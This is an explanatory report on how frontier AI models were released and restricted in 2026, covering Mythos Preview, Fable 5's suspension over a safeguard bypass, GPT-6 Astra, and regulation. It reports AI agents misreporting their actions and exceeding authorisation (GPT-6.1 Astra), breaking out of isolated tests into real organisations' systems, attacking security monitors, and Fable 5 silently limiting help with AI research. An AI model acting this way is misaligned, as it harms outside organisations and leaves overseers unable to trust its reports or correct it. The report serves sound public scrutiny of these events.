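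Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess serious risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and she argues that X should have included Grok in its assessment. Ofcom enforces a similar duty in Britain, and in October it began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it. Proper enforcement might have prevented much of the harm on X. But the new ban fills a gap because it also applies to small companies and to apps outside large platforms.

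The EU ban on sexualized deepfakes depends heavily on enforcement. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

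## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

xAI opened Grok's image editor to everyone and restricted it only after people had abused it. With Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, Anthropic began with the restriction. In April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely that September, but kept its most advanced hacking functions for selected users.

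Restricted access is a middle option between full release and none, which is useful when the same ability can do both good and harm. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, criminals could have searched for flaws at the same time as the people responsible for repairing them. Withholding the model entirely would have left many of the flaws in place until another developer's model exposed them. A cyberattack can do lasting harm, for instance if the hacker copies medical records. Repairs also last, because a repaired flaw can't be used against anyone who has installed the update, so even a few months' head start can benefit defenders permanently.

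### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, explains the decision. Within a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

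Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It intended to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. Eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

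Publishing the flaws straight away would have removed most of the benefit of the head start. Anthropic described only some of the flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a code it could later use to prove what it had known, without revealing the details to attackers.

### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

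The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

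The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model did something that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the exercise, so the failure may not reflect its ability to attack the equipment itself.

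CyberScoop reported that a newer checkpoint took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that some outsiders had tested an early checkpoint, found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. The Glasswing partners had a much stronger version, so tests on the early checkpoint made the model look less dangerous than the version in use.

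### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update does not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

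Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

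About 90% of the flaws that researchers assessed were real, though many were less serious than the model had estimated. If the remaining flaws were confirmed at the same rate, the search had already found nearly 3,900 serious ones. At 75 repairs every six weeks, maintainers would need about six years to fix them all. The pace should improve, because most of the reports were recent and a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. But some maintainers could not keep up and had asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

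Access to the model was therefore no longer the main constraint on open-source security. Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations alongside the $100 million in credits. In hindsight, more of the help should have gone to the people doing the repairs. Companies could repair their own code faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

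On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them and distributing the updates.

### A public version with filters

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. The main difference was a set of filters called classifiers. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

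Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists and security researchers lost much of the new model's benefit. Dianne Penn of Anthropic called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company expected to relax it as testing continued.

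The timing is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, so the work was well under way when it wrote the earlier post. Still, the launch announcement says only that the safeguards had improved over several months and that Anthropic wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly".

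In more than 1,000 hours of attempts before the launch, outsiders to whom Anthropic had offered rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. But AISI had already made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another week or two might have shown whether it would succeed.

Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users when this happened. Policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic soon agreed to notify users.

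### Who ordered the suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government forced Anthropic to suspend it. Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and at least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder. The White House spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

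Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

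According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It believed the real concern was the bypass, which it said amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

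Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's technique had also led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

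This makes the bypass look minor, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had given Moussouris the report. Officials may also have had information they did not publish. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. The evidence for that suspicion was unclear.

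Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says researchers at the Commerce Department tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and if weaker models really could do the same work, it gave the public little added security.

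The government gained a larger role in future releases. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide computing power for government tests. It also proposed rating each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass mattered.

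Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a fair process set out in law. A person familiar with the order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the letter, much faster than OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Under the company's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than "High".

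OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of its ability to write attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the test material in training. The company therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a file.

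OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and added monitoring that could stop the model from acting without permission. Restricting access cannot remove the danger of a model acting without permission, because this can happen even when every user is honest. OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. In a later simulation with cyber safeguards switched off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 56% of tests tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did.

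OpenAI began the release on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI published the system card at launch, so outsiders could not examine the full evidence beforehand.

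OpenAI's restriction on Astra had a different purpose from Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks with Mythos Preview before it released Fable 5. OpenAI gave them very little time alone with Astra and relied mainly on keeping the dangerous functions away from attackers for as long as the model was in use. It acknowledged that the safeguards would initially obstruct legitimate security work more than it ultimately intended.

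### How much time the restrictions gained

Withholding a model does not slow down rival developers, so defenders' head start lasts only until a rival releases a similar model. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the corporate network test, with 3 successes in 10 attempts and an average of about 22 steps, as The Decoder also reported. By that measure, defenders had a lead of weeks. Their lead was probably longer in practice, because Glasswing partners had the stronger version.

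On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" less than five months after Project Glasswing launched, although the two companies' assessments can't be compared directly. If open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, an open model could match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, and attackers could then use it as freely as defenders.

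Such a head start is short given how quickly models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The time Anthropic gained was enough to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but not to clear the backlog in open-source software.

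Restricting access to a model also requires keeping it secure. Build Fast with AI reports that a misconfigured website exposed internal documents about Mythos on 26 March, before the announcement. If the model's weights had leaked instead, the restriction would have ended permanently.

### Choosing who benefits

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could protect themselves with the best available tool. Most of the named partners were large American technology companies that could already afford good security. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access or were about to get it.

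Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The benefits also extend beyond the partners, since everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes. This argument is good for widely shared software but weaker for a hospital that relies on a system built only for it.

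The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over the work. In October, it made access easier to apply for by opening a programme for security professionals with three levels of access, each of which includes its most capable models. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the original restriction was fair. He found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

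### Filters that may fail

A public version with filters reaches far more people, but it also lets attackers keep trying, and they may need only one good answer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, the chance of avoiding at least one refusal in ten attempts would be 59%. The real danger is lower, because an answer may be useless, other filters may block it and OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account.

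Both companies admit that no single safeguard is reliable. Anthropic says that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them narrow or hard to develop and to catch the people using them. For this purpose, it keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which somewhat reduces its customers' privacy. OpenAI combines refusals with filters, monitoring and a team that responds to new bypasses at any hour. Combining safeguards can limit how many people misuse a model, but it works less well against a patient expert.

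### Caution or marketing

A company can also make a product more desirable by calling it too dangerous to sell. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) urged security teams to look past the marketing and consider the burdens of using such a model. There may also have been practical reasons for the limits. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure whether it had enough computing power.

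AISI's results and Mozilla's repairs are the best evidence that the danger was not invented. They show that Mythos Preview had unusual abilities, but not that Anthropic acted only out of caution, since a justified restriction can also be good publicity. OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" just after giving the model its highest danger rating.

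## Releases cancelled or delayed in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the model's successor because it had got worse in two areas of safety. Two months later, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model and held back some releases. Both companies acted before the public could use the models. But AI systems from four developers had already broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and no check at release could have prevented those break-ins.

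### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at finishing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model had slipped in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went beyond what they had authorised. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

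Both faults are more dangerous in an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, than in a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent can delete files or send messages, and withdrawing the model later doesn't reverse those actions. Dishonest reports also delay discovery of the damage. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day, oversteps its limits in one task in 1,000, and admits it nine times out of ten. Its users would be unaware of 100 unauthorised actions a day. If it overstepped twice as often and admitted it only eight times in ten, they would be unaware of 400.

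OpenAI could not just train the model to stop at every obstacle. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". For example, if an agent repairing a program lacks the password for a database, a lazy agent gives up and an overreaching one looks for somebody else's password. A good agent does the rest of the work and asks for the password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which may have contributed to the problem.

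Outsiders cannot tell how serious the faults were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the cancellation but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the cancellation and called for independent oversight of such decisions.

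In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because its measurements were good and only a few testers were uneasy. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had tests for the faults that mattered, and it accepted their results even though the model was more capable. The contrast is still encouraging, but it does not show what OpenAI would do if the scores were good and its testers were worried.

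OpenAI has kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not solve the problem. For example, a model rewarded for admitting unauthorised actions might learn to admit only the kinds that the test can detect. OpenAI would need to measure the improvement on new tasks that were not used in training.

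The cancellation applied to only one model. At its developer conference the next day, OpenAI upgraded its smaller and cheaper model to GPT-6.1 Sol (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), so customers waited 50 days from the cancellation for a better flagship. OpenAI reported that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The delay was a small loss compared with the harm a dishonest agent could do with access to millions of people's files.

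According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated "High" in capability for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates and most of the details in this table.

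| Developer | Disclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face, the site for sharing models |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude entered three organisations' systems; staff found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse entered another company's systems after a contractor's test gave it internet access by mistake |
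| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, by guessing a password or using ones it found online |

These were mostly tests of hacking ability, in which the model should attack only a prepared target on an isolated network. If the network is accidentally connected to the internet, the model may attack a real system instead, by mistake or because doing so helps it complete the task. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Irregular, the contractor that ran Meta's test, was also connected to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Developers that hire the same contractor can therefore have the same weakness.

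OpenAI later disclosed more incidents, in which its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and had posted on photo-sharing websites 53 images that users had given ChatGPT. It also said that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two American government agencies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, found attempts to hack a Canadian government site. The attempts resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

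These organisations could be harmed by an unreleased model without using it. Such a model has no exposure in the sense used for the earlier cases, even if it can reach many outside systems. Staged release does not help either, because these break-ins happened during testing, before the first stage. Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, connect to tools or use in a test. They also need isolation that still works if a contractor makes a mistake, and monitoring that can stop an agent quickly.

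OpenAI applied its strictest standard later, at release to users. Jain said that development inside the company must also be safe, but that the bar was "extremely high" for models it ships to users. ITPro noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. In the week before the cancellation, the company had halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI treats the two decisions as separate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. The training halt addressed the risk of a model escaping its restrictions, and the cancellation protected future customers.

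### What Anthropic delayed

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since around that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law and describes what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

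Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for a future model from November to January, a delay of six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Separately, it paused the general release of some finished models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. News reports conflated these decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for instance, described the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release.

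The pause on releases was partial. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" paused general release and pushed back "some model launches", so it is hard to judge how much the public went without. With the models' names and original launch dates, outsiders could at least compare the delay with the company's usual pace.

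Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the training delay. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal. Finishing this work before training makes sense, because a theft would be as irreversible as an open-weight release, and the stolen model would not have had the testing that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

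The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and Anthropic will decide when its safety work is finished. However, the company had disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, which described postponing training by "more than a month" to protect its model weights. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm the rest if the company let them publish when training began.

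### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period for its own research. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use the model to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

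The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with no human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. They already speed up that work. METR, which spent nearly three months examining Anthropic from the inside, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the gain probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than to work alone. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

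A waiting period gives people time to find a fault before it affects the next model. Suppose a new model sometimes misreports its actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. If researchers immediately use it to write training code and grade its successor's answers, the new model might reward the same kind of dishonesty. They could later delete it, but they would have to find out which parts of its successor they could still trust. They would have to repeat this work for each later model in the chain.

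Two weeks is short for this purpose, since it contains only ten business days and the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 for most evaluations of serious risks. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every three months, its two-week rule would keep each one out of capability research for about 15% of the time before the next, compared with 66% for a 60-day wait and nearly all of it for a 90-day wait. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so even 90 days would not stop development. It would mainly ensure that each model had been under study for three months before researchers used it to build another.

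The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole. A model that finds faults in training data may make the next model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides whether that counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches points out that the essay does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which projects used the new model. Anthropic calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can end them at any time.

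Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits cap how far a company may scale a technology, and the cap changes as evidence arrives. Amodei instead proposes a wait with a fixed minimum that the agency can lengthen, but the wait does not limit the size of the step that follows. He addresses size in a separate proposal, in which an agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. His essay does not suggest values for these thresholds.

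### What a delay costs the company

Amodei describes six weeks as substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. It would use up about 23% of a six-month lead over a Chinese rival, or 12% of a 12-month lead.

Competition was close that autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 on Artificial Analysis's combined index of model abilities, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). While GPT-6 Astra, at about 57, was still OpenAI's best public model, both competitors had overtaken it, so OpenAI probably lost some customers because of the cancellation. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November,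 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

This pressure had already led Anthropic to remove a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its lead was narrow in November, so the new policy probably did not require it to delay anything, but it did so anyway. Still, Anthropic has dropped one promise under pressure and could drop another, which is a good reason not to rely on the 14 days.

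Investors are a new source of pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day, then fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares had dropped below their $83 issue price in the week before the essay, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). They rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

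The share price rise weakens the claim that a listed company cannot withstand a six-week delay, but it does not show that investors welcomed the delay. They had known about it since the prospectus, and the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. A longer delay, or one that let a rival take Anthropic's largest customers, would be harder to withstand.

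The timing has also led critics to suspect marketing. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings this year repeatedly came close to a product launch or a step towards the listing, but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launches products so often that a warning on almost any date would fall near one. In October, Amodei wrote that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the restriction set the company back far more than the training delay did, though its account of that loss attracted less attention.

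### The dispute over slowing down

Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's September call for slower development and outside evaluation. OpenAI had written in a report on its agents that the industry had not made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to continue scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and said that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said.

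President Trump rejects stronger restrictions, citing the economic benefits of the AI boom, and calls the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". Both men have an interest in continued growth, Huang most directly, but their scepticism about extinction may still be justified. Even if extinction were impossible, developers would have good reason to prevent more break-ins like those of the summer.

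AI companies that manage their own risks also decide when the public learns of a failure, unless the law requires them to report it. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked. The companies do know their own systems best, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser, thinks they should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic".

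In September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example supports judging each model separately, since a company with a safe model has no reason to wait for a company with an unsafe one. It is less reassuring about development as a whole, because Muse had broken into another company's systems before delaying its public release could protect anyone.

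Another common objection is that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. A six-week delay is short compared with an American lead of 6 to 12 months, but repeated delays could eliminate that lead, and a Chinese developer might release the weights of a model that American companies had withheld. Amodei shares this concern enough to oppose a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He would combine slower development with stricter controls on chip exports to China.

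Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has thought carefully about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. He also fears that established companies would write rules that new competitors cannot afford. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which spares small companies but still burdens a new one that gets close to the leaders. An agency could reduce this burden by paying for the tests. It is harder to remove the danger that an official wrongly blocks a model, as the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. That danger is a good reason to publish the criteria and allow a quick appeal.

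Some people who want stricter rules also criticise the essay. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of its proposals but doubts that risk reports and tests will restrain a company that wants to evade them. He also says the developers have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks slowing down is the wrong goal and that governments should set enforceable limits rather than let the companies lead.

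Anthropic's private proposals were also weaker than its public ones. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress and that Politico reported on 16 October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the summer's known break-ins came close to either threshold. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. After Politico's report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change that part of the draft.

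### What the law required in December 2026

A law can require a company to disclose its risks, accept an outside audit, wait before a release, or withdraw a model. Most of the American rules then in force or about to take effect concerned disclosure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not require an outside audit or set a waiting period.

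The summer's break-ins may not have counted as critical safety incidents under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore discover that its agent had broken into three businesses and have no duty under the law to tell the state.

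The duty to follow a published framework looks stronger because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes and explains the change. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may therefore face no penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

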